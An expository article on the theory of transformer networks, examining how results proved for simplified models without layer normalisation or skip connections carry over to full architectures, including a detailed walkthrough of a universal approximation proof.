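# Simplified transformers in theory: what carries over to full architectures with normalisation and residual connections

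## The transformer block and the parts that theorists leave out

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens (such as words, word fragments or image patches) into a list of vectors and passes that list through a stack of similar layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the design for machine translation, and large language models still use versions of it. Each layer, or block, combines self-attention, a small feed-forward network, skip connections and layer normalisation.

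People who prove theorems about transformers rarely keep all four parts. They drop the layer normalisation or the skip connections, or give every layer the same weights, which lets them show what the remaining network can compute or where its vectors end up after many layers. Networks in everyday use have the missing parts, and only some of the theorems still hold when those parts are put back. Occasionally, whether a theorem holds depends on a detail as small as a constant of one millionth in a denominator.

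### One block in full

Each token enters a block as a vector of $d$ numbers, called its token representation. For the first block, this vector combines an embedding of the token with information about its position. The $n$ vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ form the rows of an $n$ by $d$ matrix $X$.

Self-attention is the only part of the block in which tokens affect one another. Three learned matrices give every token a query, a key and a value:

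$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V .$$

The dot product of query $i$ with key $j$ is a score for how well the two tokens match. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, and the resulting weights average the values:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\, q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} e^{\beta\, q_i\cdot k_m}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

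In matrix form the output is $AXW_V$. The entries of $A$ are positive and each row sums to one, so $A$ is an averaging matrix. The factor $\beta$, the inverse temperature, controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the best match. Vaswani and colleagues set it to $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of a query. They chose this value because the dot product of two random vectors with independent entries of mean zero and variance one has variance $d_k$, and they suspected that large scores would leave the softmax with almost no gradient. Models that predict the next token add a mask, which sets the weights on later tokens to zero.

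A block runs several such operations in parallel. Each one, a head, has its own matrices, and an output matrix $W_O$ brings the results back to $d$ dimensions:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(h)} X\, W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)} .$$

The original base model had $d = 512$ and eight heads with queries of length 64.

The feed-forward network, or MLP, follows attention and acts on each token separately: $\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$. Its inner layer is wider than the token representation, with 2,048 units in the original transformer.

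A transformer block has two sublayers, attention and an MLP. A skip connection around each sublayer $F$ adds its input to its output, so $X$ becomes $X + F(X)$. Nguyen and Salazar (2019), in *Transformers without Tears*, explain why the skip connection should leave the input unscaled. If the input were multiplied by some $\lambda$ at every layer, an early layer's contribution would shrink or grow exponentially with the number of layers after it. With $\lambda = 0.9$, about half a percent would remain after 50 layers.

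Layer normalisation (LN) brings each token's vector to a standard size. For a vector $x$ with entries $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(d)}$,

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + b, \qquad \mu = \frac1d\sum_{k} x^{(k)}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac1d\sum_{k}\big(x^{(k)}-\mu\big)^2 .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's own entries, $\gamma$ and $b$ are a learned scale and shift with one number per coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) gives the formula without $\varepsilon$, which implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. When $\varepsilon = 0$, multiplying a token by any positive number leaves its normalised version unchanged.

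In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, Zhang and Sennrich (2019) argued that subtracting the mean contributes little. Their RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries and has no shift. When the mean is zero, this division is the same as LN's. In their tests, RMSNorm gave quality comparable to LN's and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model.

The constant $\varepsilon$ barely affects ordinary tokens. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, RMSNorm gives a token whose root mean square is 1 the same size as it would with $\varepsilon = 0$, to six decimal places. A token whose root mean square is 0.001 comes out at 71 percent of that size, and the outputs for still smaller tokens shrink towards zero. Theorems that set $\varepsilon = 0$ therefore concern a slightly different function. The difference is large only near the origin for RMSNorm, but for LN it is large whenever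 a token's entries are nearly equal, even if the vector's norm is large, because $\sigma$ is then tiny.

### Where the normalisation goes

The original transformer normalises after the sum. This is the Post-LN arrangement:

$$Y = \mathrm{LN}\big(X + \mathrm{Attn}(X)\big), \qquad X' = \mathrm{LN}\big(Y + \mathrm{MLP}(Y)\big).$$

The Pre-LN arrangement normalises only what each sublayer reads, and adds one more LN after the last block:

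$$Y = X + \mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathrm{LN}(X)\big), \qquad X' = Y + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(Y)\big).$$

A Post-LN network normalises each token's vector at the end of every block, which controls its size. A Pre-LN network normalises only the copy that each sublayer receives and doesn't rescale the running sum until the end of the network, so a token's vector can grow from layer to layer.

*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang et al., 2020) showed that the placement of layer normalisation strongly affects training. Its Post-LN translation model needed a warm-up, a period in which the learning rate rises slowly from near zero. The model scored about 34 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, with warm-up and 8.45 without it. Pre-LN models trained without warm-up and reached comparable final results. Post-LN can still score higher on some tasks. On English-to-German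 translation, Nguyen and Salazar measured 27.58 BLEU for Post-LN and 26.83 for Pre-LN. But Pre-LN became the standard choice for large models because it is easier to train at depth.

*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ten ways to build deep transformers, describes Pre-LN with skip connections as the predominant design of modern language models, usually with RMSNorm as the normaliser. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek among the model families that use RMSNorm.

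Recent models use more elaborate versions of both parts. Trinity Large normalises the input and output of every sublayer before adding the result to the skip path (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). DeepSeek-V4 widens the skip path into several parallel streams per token, which a learned matrix mixes at each layer (DeepSeek, 2026). The matrix has non-negative entries, and each row and column sums to one, so the mixing cannot amplify the signal. Kimi K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks and replaces the plain running sum with a learned weighted combination of at most nine earlier sources (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026).

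The choice of skip connection can affect whether a deeper, narrower model does better. At about 400 million parameters, Wang and colleagues found that going from 16 wide layers to 32 narrower ones raised the loss of an ordinary Pre-LN model from 2.759 to 2.782, but lowered the loss of a model with several skip streams from 2.729 to 2.699. A theorem about $X + F(X)$, which has only one skip stream, therefore still simplifies some of the newest systems.

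### Two tokens in two dimensions

A small example separates the effects of the parts. It has two tokens, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ all equal to the identity matrix and $\beta = 1$. Each token scores 1 against itself and 0 against the other, so the softmax gives it a weight of $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$ on itself and $1/(e+1) \approx 0.27$ on the other.

| After one step | First token | Second token | Distance apart | Angle between |
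|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 90° |
| Attention alone | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.65 | 50° |
| Attention with a skip connection | (1.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 1.73) | 2.07 | 72° |
| The same, rescaled to unit length | (0.99, 0.15) | (0.15, 0.99) | 1.18 | 72° |

Attention alone replaces each token with a point on the segment between the two, which brings them closer together. The skip connection then adds the original vector back. The tokens are now farther apart than at the start because both have grown from length 1 to length 1.75, but the angle between them is smaller. Whether they have come together depends on whether one measures distance or angle, and disagreements in the literature sometimes stem from this difference. Rescaling discards the lengths and keeps the angle.

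The gap between the variants widens quickly. After a second step, the tokens are 0.07 apart with attention alone but still 0.88 apart with the skip connection and rescaling.

The last row divides by length without subtracting a mean because, in two dimensions, full LN with $\gamma = 1$, $b = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0$ would send every vector with unequal entries to $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$, preserving only which entry is larger. People have also trained models with division by length. Nguyen and Salazar call it ScaleNorm when a single learned number sets the common length, and it matched or beat LN in most of their translation tests.

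### What each omission buys

**Normalisation.** LN divides each token by a number that depends on that same token, and this makes it awkward to handle. With $\gamma = 1$, and with $y = x - \mu$ for the centred vector, its derivative, as *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) works it out, is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{LN}(x)}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}\left(I - \frac{y y^{\top}}{\|y\|^2 + d\varepsilon}\right)\left(I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\right).$$

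If $\varepsilon = 0$, the first factor grows without bound as the entries of $x$ approach a common value, so no single constant limits how fast the output can change. Dropping LN removes this problem. It also makes it easier to construct a network by hand for a given computation, because one can write a number into one coordinate and read it unchanged several layers later, whereas LN rescales every coordinate when any one of them changes. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of such constructions, defines its basic layer without LN and treats LN separately.

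A milder option keeps the normalisation but idealises it. In *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, Rigollet (2026) keeps every token on the unit sphere by removing the part of its motion that would change its length. This leaves out $\varepsilon$, mean subtraction and the learned parameters. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that, with the learned scale included, normalised tokens lie on an ellipsoid, which is centred at the origin for RMSNorm.

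**Skip connections.** Remove these, along with LN and the MLP, and keep one head. The whole network of $L$ layers then collapses into a product,

$$X_L = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1\, X_0\, W_1 W_2\cdots W_L ,$$

where $W_k$ merges the value and output matrices of layer $k$. The matrices $A_k$ still depend on the tokens, but each is an averaging matrix, and mathematicians have known for a long time how products of averaging matrices behave. With the skip connections in place the same expression expands into $2^L$ terms, one for each subset of layers. For 12 layers that makes 4,096 terms, one of which is the untouched input $X_0$.

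**Depth and weights.** Real transformers have different weights in every layer. If the layers share weights instead, the model applies the same map repeatedly, $X_{k+1} = F(X_k)$, and is an autonomous dynamical system. One can then look for fixed points and check whether they are stable. If the map changes from layer to layer, there may be no fixed point common to all layers.

Some theorists go further and treat depth as continuous. The update $X_{k+1} = X_k + F_k(X_k)$ has the form of one step in the numerical solution of a differential equation, so they replace the stack of layers with the equation $\dot X_t = F_t(X_t)$ and analyse it with calculus. This requires the skip connection, because without the term $X_k$ the update is no longer a small change to $X_k$, and there is no small step whose limit can be taken. Papers on continuous depth and papers on products of averaging matrices therefore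 start from incompatible simplifications, even when the findings of both are described as results about "attention".

When the number of tokens $n$ is large, theorists replace the list of tokens with a distribution $\mu_t$ over the space of token vectors. Each token then moves according to an average over $\mu_t$, and a single equation for the distribution replaces $n$ coupled equations. This discards the order of the tokens, except for any positional information encoded in their vectors.

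Without the MLP, only the interaction between tokens remains. With one head, each layer has one matrix $A$ instead of a sum of several. Using a single head is fairly harmless for questions about what a transformer can compute, since Yang and colleagues show that several single-head layers can replace one multi-head layer. No such conversion applies to questions about how tokens move over a fixed number of layers.

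Setting $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ to the identity turns the scores into dot products $x_i \cdot x_j$, which are symmetric. The attention weights are still not symmetric, because each token has its own softmax denominator. Rigollet therefore also studies a variant that replaces these denominators with $n$. The interaction between two tokens is then symmetric, and the tokens together follow the gradient of a single energy function.

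Hardmax is one of two common replacements for softmax. It puts all the weight on the best-scoring tokens, which makes attention an exact lookup, and it is the limit of softmax as $\beta$ grows. If the best of $n$ tokens leads every other by a gap $g$, the softmax and hardmax weights differ in total by at most $2ne^{-g}$, according to a lemma that Yang and colleagues reproduce. For a gap of 10, this bound is 0.09 with 1,000 tokens but 91 with a million, which is uninformative because the difference can never exceed 2. On the unit sphere with identity matrices, every token's best match is itself, so under hardmax no token moves. Rigollet avoids this by forbidding tokens to attend to themselves.

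The other replacement makes attention linear. In their theoretical analysis, Xiong and colleagues set the query and key matrices to zero, which gives every token the weight $1/n$. Attention then becomes a plain average followed by multiplication by a matrix, and one can calculate the expected size of the gradients at the start of training by hand.

Theorists combine these omissions in different ways. Rigollet's main model has normalisation and a continuous form of the skip connection, but no MLP. The basic layer in the *Cookbook* has an MLP and skip connections but no normalisation. Xiong and colleagues keep every type of component but make the attention uniform. A theorem about one of these models need not hold for the other two, let alone for the full block.

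## What it means for a result to transfer

A result transfers when a conclusion about a simplified model also holds for the full architecture. How much one can infer without further work depends on whether the simplification fixed some weights or removed an operation.

### Restricting weights and deleting operations

Using the same weights in every layer, setting $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ to the identity, and setting an MLP to zero are all restrictions, because the simplified network is still a full network with particular weight values. When an MLP is set to zero, the skip connection around it still passes the tokens on.

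Removing LN is a deletion because no choice of its learned scale and shift turns it into the identity. It would still divide by the token's standard deviation. Removing a skip connection is also a deletion, because a plain skip connection has no weight to set to zero.

If a restricted network can do a task, then so can a full network, because any network of the restricted kind is also a full network. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that apply one block of layers repeatedly, with filler symbols after the input as working space. It shows that about $\log^d N$ repetitions on an input of length $N$ are enough to evaluate Boolean circuits whose depth grows at the same rate. An ordinary network of equal depth can do this too, by repeating the block's weights through its layers. The paper also proves that the looped networks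 can do nothing more, but extending this limit to networks with different weights in each layer needs a separate argument.

Claims about what every network does as depth grows don't transfer to fuller models either. The tokens $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ again provide an example. With the attention matrix $A$ held at its initial value, each layer computes $X + AXH$, where $H$ is the merged value and output matrix. If $H$ is the identity, the angle between the tokens falls from 90° to 72° after one layer and to 5° after ten. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, prove that tokens approach a common direction in this model whenever the eigenvalues of $H$ are all positive. But if $H$ is minus the identity, the part that the tokens have in common cancels in the first layer. The tokens become $(0.27,-0.27)$ and $(-0.27,0.27)$, and they point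 in opposite directions at every later depth. The claim that tokens approach a common direction in every network is therefore false once $H$ can vary, even though it holds when $H$ is fixed to the identity.

Training claims fail to carry over from restricted networks to the full architecture for a different reason. Once the fixed weights are free to train, gradient descent generally changes them, so the network is no longer one of the restricted networks. In *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier convergence proof for fixing the MLP's matrices to the identity. They train all the matrices of a one-layer transformer and prove that, from a suitable starting point, the loss shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. Their model has attention, an MLP and skip connections but no layer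 normalisation.

When a simplified model deletes a component, results don't automatically transfer between it and the full architecture in either direction. Suppose LN has $\varepsilon = 0$, $\gamma = 1$ and $b = 0$. A network without LN can copy its input to its output, but a network that ends in LN can't, because all its outputs have the same norm. LN also maps $(\delta,-\delta)$ to $(1,-1)$ and $(-\delta,\delta)$ to $(-1,1)$ for every positive $\delta$. A network of only softmax attention and MLPs can't reproduce this jump at the origin, because it is continuous.

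A negative result about a simplified transformer can carry over to the full architecture if its proof also covers the omitted operation. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect*, consider transformers that receive information about position only inside the softmax. If the input is $n$ identical tokens, attention gives every token the same average, whatever the weights are, because each row of weights sums to one. The MLP and the normalisation act on each token separately and treat equal tokens equally, so the outputs are identical and the network can't approximate a function that requires them to differ. The argument works for any normalisation that acts on one token at a time.

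Other impossibility proofs are less robust. Yang and colleagues describe one that requires every operation on a single token to have a bounded rate of change. Layer normalisation (LN) does not meet this condition when $\varepsilon = 0$.

### Can padding switch layer normalisation off?

The rule for deletions seems to have an exception. A full network might be able to imitate one without layer normalisation (LN) if some of its coordinates served only to keep LN's mean and standard deviation steady.

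They can. Suppose a token holds $m$ useful numbers, $x$. Store them alongside their negatives, then append $r$ coordinates equal to $1$ and $r$ equal to $-1$. The mean of the whole vector is zero and its variance is $(\|x\|^2 + r)/(m + r)$. If the learned scale is $\sqrt{r/(m+r)}$ and the shift is zero, LN with $\varepsilon = 0$ acts on the useful part as

$$x \;\longmapsto\; \frac{x}{\sqrt{1 + \|x\|^2/r}} .$$

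The relative error is at most $\|x\|^2/(2r)$, so on any bounded set of tokens, enough padding brings LN arbitrarily close to the identity. A positive $\varepsilon$ changes only the constants. The required width can be large, though. A token of length 10 keeps 71 percent of its length when $r = 100$, and 99.5 percent when $r = 10{,}000$.

Padding with larger values takes fewer coordinates, since a single pair $N, -N$ has the same effect as $N^2$ pairs of size 1. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of this trick to build a transformer that performs one step of gradient descent on a linear regression problem given in its input. Its padding entries are $N$ and $-N$ minus the sum of the useful entries, which makes the mean zero without storing the negatives of $x$.

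If the useful numbers take only a few values, the imitation can even be exact. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives constructions whose entries are all 0, 1 or −1, and replaces each entry with four coordinates:

$$0 \to (1,-1,1,-1), \qquad 1 \to (1,1,-1,-1), \qquad -1 \to (-1,-1,1,1).$$

Every such vector has mean zero and variance one, so layer normalisation leaves it unchanged. The average of the first two coordinates recovers the original number.

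The standard deviation is the only nonlinear part of layer normalisation (LN). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) points out that if it is held constant, LN is a linear map plus a shift, which can be merged into the next weight matrix. In its theory of signals at random initialisation, *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) treats the standard deviation as constant in wide layers, because the value computed from a token's own entries converges, as width grows, to the standard deviation of the distribution those entries come from. This is not guaranteed to hold after training.

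With padding, many existence claims therefore still hold, but the model must be wider. Padding helps much less with claims about behaviour over many layers. When $H$ is the identity, the two tokens in the earlier example have length 724 after ten layers, so $r$ would have to be far greater than 500,000. This requirement roughly quadruples with each further layer, so no finite amount of padding works at every depth.

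Padding does not help with impossibility claims either, because showing that LN adds no power requires imitating LN in a network that lacks it. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) gives constructions in both directions for networks with finite numerical precision. To imitate a layer without LN, it stores each number with its negative and has the MLP set extra coordinates so that all token vectors have equal length. To imitate LN, it uses an MLP as a look-up table, which is possible because a vector of fixed size and finite precision can take only finitely many values. For 512 coordinates of 16 bits each, a complete table would have $2^{8192}$ entries. The equivalence holds in principle, but we can infer little from it about networks of practical size.

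Extra coordinates can also undo a skip connection. Yang and colleagues give an exact construction for the MLP, in which the MLP computes $f(x) - x$ and the skip connection adds $x$ back to give $f(x)$. For attention, one can double the width, have attention write its output into empty coordinates, and have the MLP overwrite the old values with that output. Without LN, this turns any network that lacks skip connections into one that has them. But a theorem that all networks without skip connections collapse, such as the one by Dong and colleagues, then covers only the specific networks built this way, and not networks with slightly different weights.

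### Four strengths of transfer

The most secure way to transfer a result is to prove it again with the missing part restored. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) does this in an appendix, modifying the proofs of two of its theorems to cover Post-LN with a positive $\varepsilon$. Often a simulation can transfer many theorems at once. Svete and colleagues show that softmax attention can reproduce hardmax attention exactly if numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, so existence results for hardmax then hold for softmax too. However, their softmax networks may use a different temperature for each input length, and it is still an open question whether one fixed set of parameters could work for all lengths.

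A result transfers in a weaker sense if full models show the same qualitative behaviour. Dovonon and colleagues measured how similar token representations become in several pre-trained networks. Similarity rose with depth in four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, fell in a small one trained on CIFAR100, and went up and down in a small BERT language model. Their theory allows for both rising and falling similarity, so these measurements alone are weak evidence that it transfers. The evidence would be stronger if the eigenvalues of each network's weights had predicted whether similarity would rise or fall.

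A stricter test is whether the same rates or thresholds appear in the full architecture. Some theorems can't be tested this way because they include neither. The results of Dovonon and colleagues describe the limit of infinite depth without giving a rate, so we can't use them to judge whether 12 layers are many or few. Qin and colleagues give a convergence rate that depends on the learning rate and on quantities calculated from the initial weights, so one could add layer normalisation to their model and check whether the loss still falls at least that fast.

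Finally, one can use the theory to choose a change to a real model and check whether it has the predicted effect. Dovonon and colleagues did this by forcing the eigenvalues of $H$ into a chosen range during training. Values between −1 and 0 should keep tokens apart, and values between 0 and 1 should bring them together. In the CIFAR100 model, both changes had the predicted effect on all three measures of token similarity. On ImageNet, they had little effect except on the effective rank (a smoothed count of the independent directions among the tokens) in later layers. In the language model, the setting meant to keep tokens apart changed the angles somewhat but had little effect on the other two measures, while the setting meant to bring them together changed those two measures somewhat but had little effect on the angles.

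Layer normalisation (LN) may explain part of this. When Dovonon and colleagues applied a single layer 128 times, negative LN weights reversed the predicted effect in the Pre-LN arrangement. In Post-LN, the effect still went in the predicted direction, though layers meant to keep tokens apart tended to be unstable.

A result can have one of these forms of evidence without the others. A theorem re-proved with LN may still concern infinite depth, and the effect it predicts may not be visible in a 24-layer model. An intervention may work in trained networks that no theorem covers. It helps to check which form of evidence a paper provides before accepting that its result "extends to real transformers".

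### Two reasons for leaving parts out

Many papers omit layer normalisation (LN) because it is hard to analyse. *Parallel Layer Normalization for Universal Approximation* (2025) gives tractability as the usual reason in approximation theory, and Qin and colleagues leave LN out "for analytical simplicity". *A unified framework for establishing the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures* (2025) lists the missing normalisation among its limitations. None of this implies that the results transfer to models with LN, but two other justifications for omitting it do.

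Luo and colleagues prove a positive theorem that gives conditions under which a transformer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. They omit normalisation, as Yun and colleagues did in an earlier theorem of this type, because it is widely believed that normalisation "mainly helps optimization but does not hurt the expressive power".

Supporting this belief requires showing that networks with LN can imitate networks without it. The padding argument shows this for bounded inputs and a fixed number of layers, provided that there is spare width. The networks in Luo and colleagues' theorem have no spare width, because they keep exactly as many coordinates per token as the data have. With only one coordinate, LN subtracts the number from itself and returns the learned shift, whatever the input. This case is degenerate, but it shows that the belief is false in general and needs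 a condition on width.

The belief that LN never removes an ability also leaves open whether it adds any. If it does, an impossibility theorem for networks without LN could fail for networks with it. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) warns that LN can change what a transformer can express "drastically, depending on how it is modeled". Luo and colleagues don't rely on the belief for their own impossibility theorem, whose proof handles normalisation directly.

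Dovonon and colleagues give the other justification. They leave out LN and the MLP because these make their eigenvalue analysis intractable. With LN in place, they know of no general way to obtain the eigenvalues of the combined update from those of its parts. They justify the omission by citing earlier work that found simplified transformers to have "surprisingly similar behaviors as full models", and they report that the same holds for token similarity.

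This empirical claim needs separate evidence for each behaviour. A simplified model might learn from examples in its input as full models do, yet still give a wrong picture of their token geometry. The evidence should come from several trained networks and include predictions that could have turned out wrong. By that standard, the mixed results of the eigenvalue experiment partly support the claim.

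*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), which Dovonon and colleagues cite, is also more guarded than their summary suggests. It compares trained transformers with gradient descent on small regression problems. Simplified attention layers without softmax matched gradient descent closely, but adding layer normalisation made the predictions worse and weakened the match. The paper's suggestion that this loss would be negligible in deep, wide transformers is a conjecture about the full architecture, which its experiments with simplified layers could not settle.

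## Universal approximation without layer normalisation

The best-known positive result about simplified transformers is a universal approximation theorem: for every target function in a broad class and every error tolerance, some transformer approximates the function to within that tolerance. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved it for transformers with attention, MLPs and skip connections but no layer normalisation in *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?* (2019). The theorem as they stated it is false for transformers with layer normalisation, but it holds on a bounded set of inputs if each token is given two extra coordinates.

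### The theorem

The theorem concerns functions $f$ that turn $n$ token vectors of $d$ numbers into $n$ new vectors of $d$ numbers. The function must be continuous and must equal zero outside some bounded region. It must also be permutation equivariant, which means that reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way. For every such $f$, every finite $p \ge 1$ and every tolerance $\tau > 0$, there is a transformer $g$ with

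$$\left(\int \|f(X) - g(X)\|_p^p \, dX\right)^{1/p} \le \tau .$$

Every block of $g$ has two attention heads of size 1 and an MLP with four hidden units, whatever $n$ and $d$ are. The token vectors keep $d$ coordinates throughout. Only the number of blocks grows as the tolerance shrinks.

The integral adds up the error over all inputs, so $g$ may be badly wrong on a region of small volume. The theorem doesn't bound the worst error at any single input, which would be a stronger result.

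Yun and colleagues left out layer normalisation because this simplified their analysis and, in their view, preserved the basic architecture. The proof also uses a bias vector in the queries.

### Giving every token a code

The proof starts by cutting the input region into cubes of side $\delta$ and replacing $f$ with a function that is constant on each cube. Since $f$ is continuous on a bounded region, a small enough $\delta$ keeps the resulting error as small as needed. The new function can be written as a finite table, with one row per cube and $n$ output vectors in each row.

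An MLP acts on one token at a time, so it can't look up an answer that depends on the whole sequence. For example, the token "I" may need different outputs in "I am happy" and "I am Bob", so its vector has to differ between the two sentences before the MLP can treat them differently. Yun and colleagues, who give this example, define a *contextual mapping* as a function that gives each token a number, such that all the numbers within a sequence differ and no number appears in two different sequences. For permutation-equivariant networks, reorderings count as the same sequence. Averaging the tokens doesn't produce a contextual mapping, because two sequences that differ in several tokens can have the same average.

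The network does its work in three stages.

1. MLP layers round every coordinate down to a multiple of $\delta$. This takes $d/\delta + d$ layers, including one per coordinate that marks values outside the region.
2. Attention layers compute the contextual mapping. This takes $\delta^{-d} + 1$ layers.
3. MLP layers replace each code with the output vector that belongs to it, using one layer per code.

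The attention stage treats the rounded coordinates of a token as the digits of a single number $z$ in base $1/\delta$. In a head with threshold $b$, token $j$ assigns token $k$ the score $z_k(z_j - b)$. Hardmax then selects the token with the largest $z$ if $z_j$ is above the threshold, and the token with the smallest $z$ if $z_j$ is below it. Suppose two heads have thresholds just below and just above one grid value, and their outputs are subtracted. A token at that grid value then receives the difference between the largest and smallest $z$ in the sequence, and every other token receives zero.

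Yun and colleagues call this a selective shift. They multiply the difference by $\delta^{-d}$, add it to the token, and repeat this for every grid value in increasing order. Each shift makes the token's value larger than all the others, so the size of the next shift depends on the earlier ones. After the last shift, the largest value identifies the sequence up to the order of its tokens. One more attention layer adds a large multiple of that value to every token.

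So far the network uses hardmax and activation functions with sudden steps. To turn it into an ordinary transformer, the proof multiplies the attention scores by a large factor, which brings softmax close to hardmax. It also replaces each step function with a steep ramp built from four ReLUs, units of the form $\max(0,t)$, so the MLPs need four hidden units.

### Two tokens and three cells

With two tokens, one dimension and $\delta = 1/3$, each token takes the value 0, 1/3 or 2/3 after rounding. There are nine sequences. Six have two different tokens, which makes three sequences up to order:

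| Tokens | After the selective shifts | Final codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1/3 | 1.00 and 2.33 | 64.00 and 65.33 |
| 0 and 2/3 | 2.00 and 4.67 | 128.00 and 130.67 |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 1.33 and 2.67 | 73.33 and 74.67 |

In the first row, the token at 0 moves up by three times the gap of 1/3 and reaches 1. The token at 1/3 then moves up by three times the new gap of 2/3 and reaches 2.33. The last layer adds $27 \times 2.33 = 63$ to both. The token that started at 0 becomes 64 when its partner is 1/3 and 128 when its partner is 2/3, so an MLP can distinguish the two contexts.

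The three sequences with repeated tokens are not shifted, because their largest and smallest values coincide, and they end at 0, 9.33 and 18.67. The construction outputs zero for every code outside the range from 54 to 162, whatever the target is, so it can be wrong on three of the nine cells. With 100 cells per token, the share of such cells falls to 1 percent, and it keeps falling as the grid gets finer. Their contribution to the average error therefore shrinks, but the worst-case error can stay large.

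Rounding takes four layers here, and the contextual mapping takes another four. The look-up takes eight: two remove invalid codes and six handle the valid ones. If each layer occupies its own block, the network has 16 blocks. With two cells it would need 10 blocks, and with ten cells it would need 114, of which 90 would each look up a single code.

### What skip connections and positions contribute

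The construction depends on skip connections at every step. They pass tokens unchanged through any sublayer set to zero, so the proof can stack many MLP layers and then many attention layers, even though a real transformer alternates them. They also mean that each layer adds a change to its input instead of replacing it, which the proof needs because a selective shift has to move one token and leave the others exactly where they were.

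Skip connections also explain how such narrow layers can be enough. Without them, the output of an MLP with four hidden units would lie in a four-dimensional space, and that of two heads of size 1 would lie in a plane. A token with 100 coordinates would lose most of them in the first block. This shows that the construction needs skip connections, but universal approximation might still be possible without them if the layers were wider.

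Positional encodings remove the restriction to permutation-equivariant functions. Yun and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the same narrow transformers can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain if a trainable vector is added to each token before the first block. Their encoding adds $j-1$ to every coordinate of token $j$. Tokens in different positions then occupy different ranges, so they are distinct and already in order. In the small example, each of the nine sequences now gets its own codes, 18 in total. The look-up becomes longer because reorderings of the same tokens are now separate cases.

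### A position encoding that breaks universality

The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes universality as robust to architectural constraints. For example, it holds for sparse and low-rank attention if information can still travel between all the tokens, but a change that looks minor can destroy it.

Many transformers add no position vector to the tokens. Instead they use relative position encodings, which change the attention scores according to the distance between two tokens. As the identical-token argument in the previous section showed, Luo and colleagues proved that these transformers can't give different outputs to $n$ identical tokens. They turn this into a bound by choosing a target that equals $2M$ at the first position and 0 elsewhere. If the network's common output is $c$, its squared error is

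$$(2M - c)^2 + (n-1)c^2 \;\ge\; 4M^2\,\frac{n-1}{n} \;>\; M^2 .$$

Since $M$ is arbitrary, the error can be arbitrarily large, and no amount of depth or width reduces it. The proof allows any term inside the softmax, even one that depends on the tokens. It therefore covers rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by a position-dependent angle, because one can write their effect on the scores as such a term.

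Luo and colleagues' counterexample concerns the worst error at any input, while Yun and colleagues' theorem bounds the average error. The counterexample uses inputs made up of identical tokens, which have zero volume in the input space, so it doesn't by itself rule out a good average approximation. It matters in practice if a model has to handle a single repeated symbol, although a special start token would already make the tokens differ.

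Luo and colleagues fix this by multiplying the attention matrix, entry by entry, by a learned matrix that depends only on relative position. The rows no longer have to sum to one, so identical tokens can receive different outputs. Each learned matrix adds $2n-1$ parameters. They prove that the new model is universal in the averaged sense without LN. In their experiments, it solved two synthetic tasks that depend on position, while the other relative encodings failed on both.

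### Putting layer normalisation back

The construction of Yun and colleagues encodes information in the size of token values, so 64 and 128 represent different things. Layer normalisation would rescale these values after each sublayer and disturb the encoding.

Discrete data allow an encoding that LN preserves, like the four-coordinate one in the previous section. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* uses a shorter encoding, with $(1,0)$ for "true" and $(0,1)$ for "false", in transformers that evaluate logical formulas about strings. Both pairs have mean 1/2 and variance 1/4, so LN applies the same shift and scale to both, and its learned parameters can undo this change.

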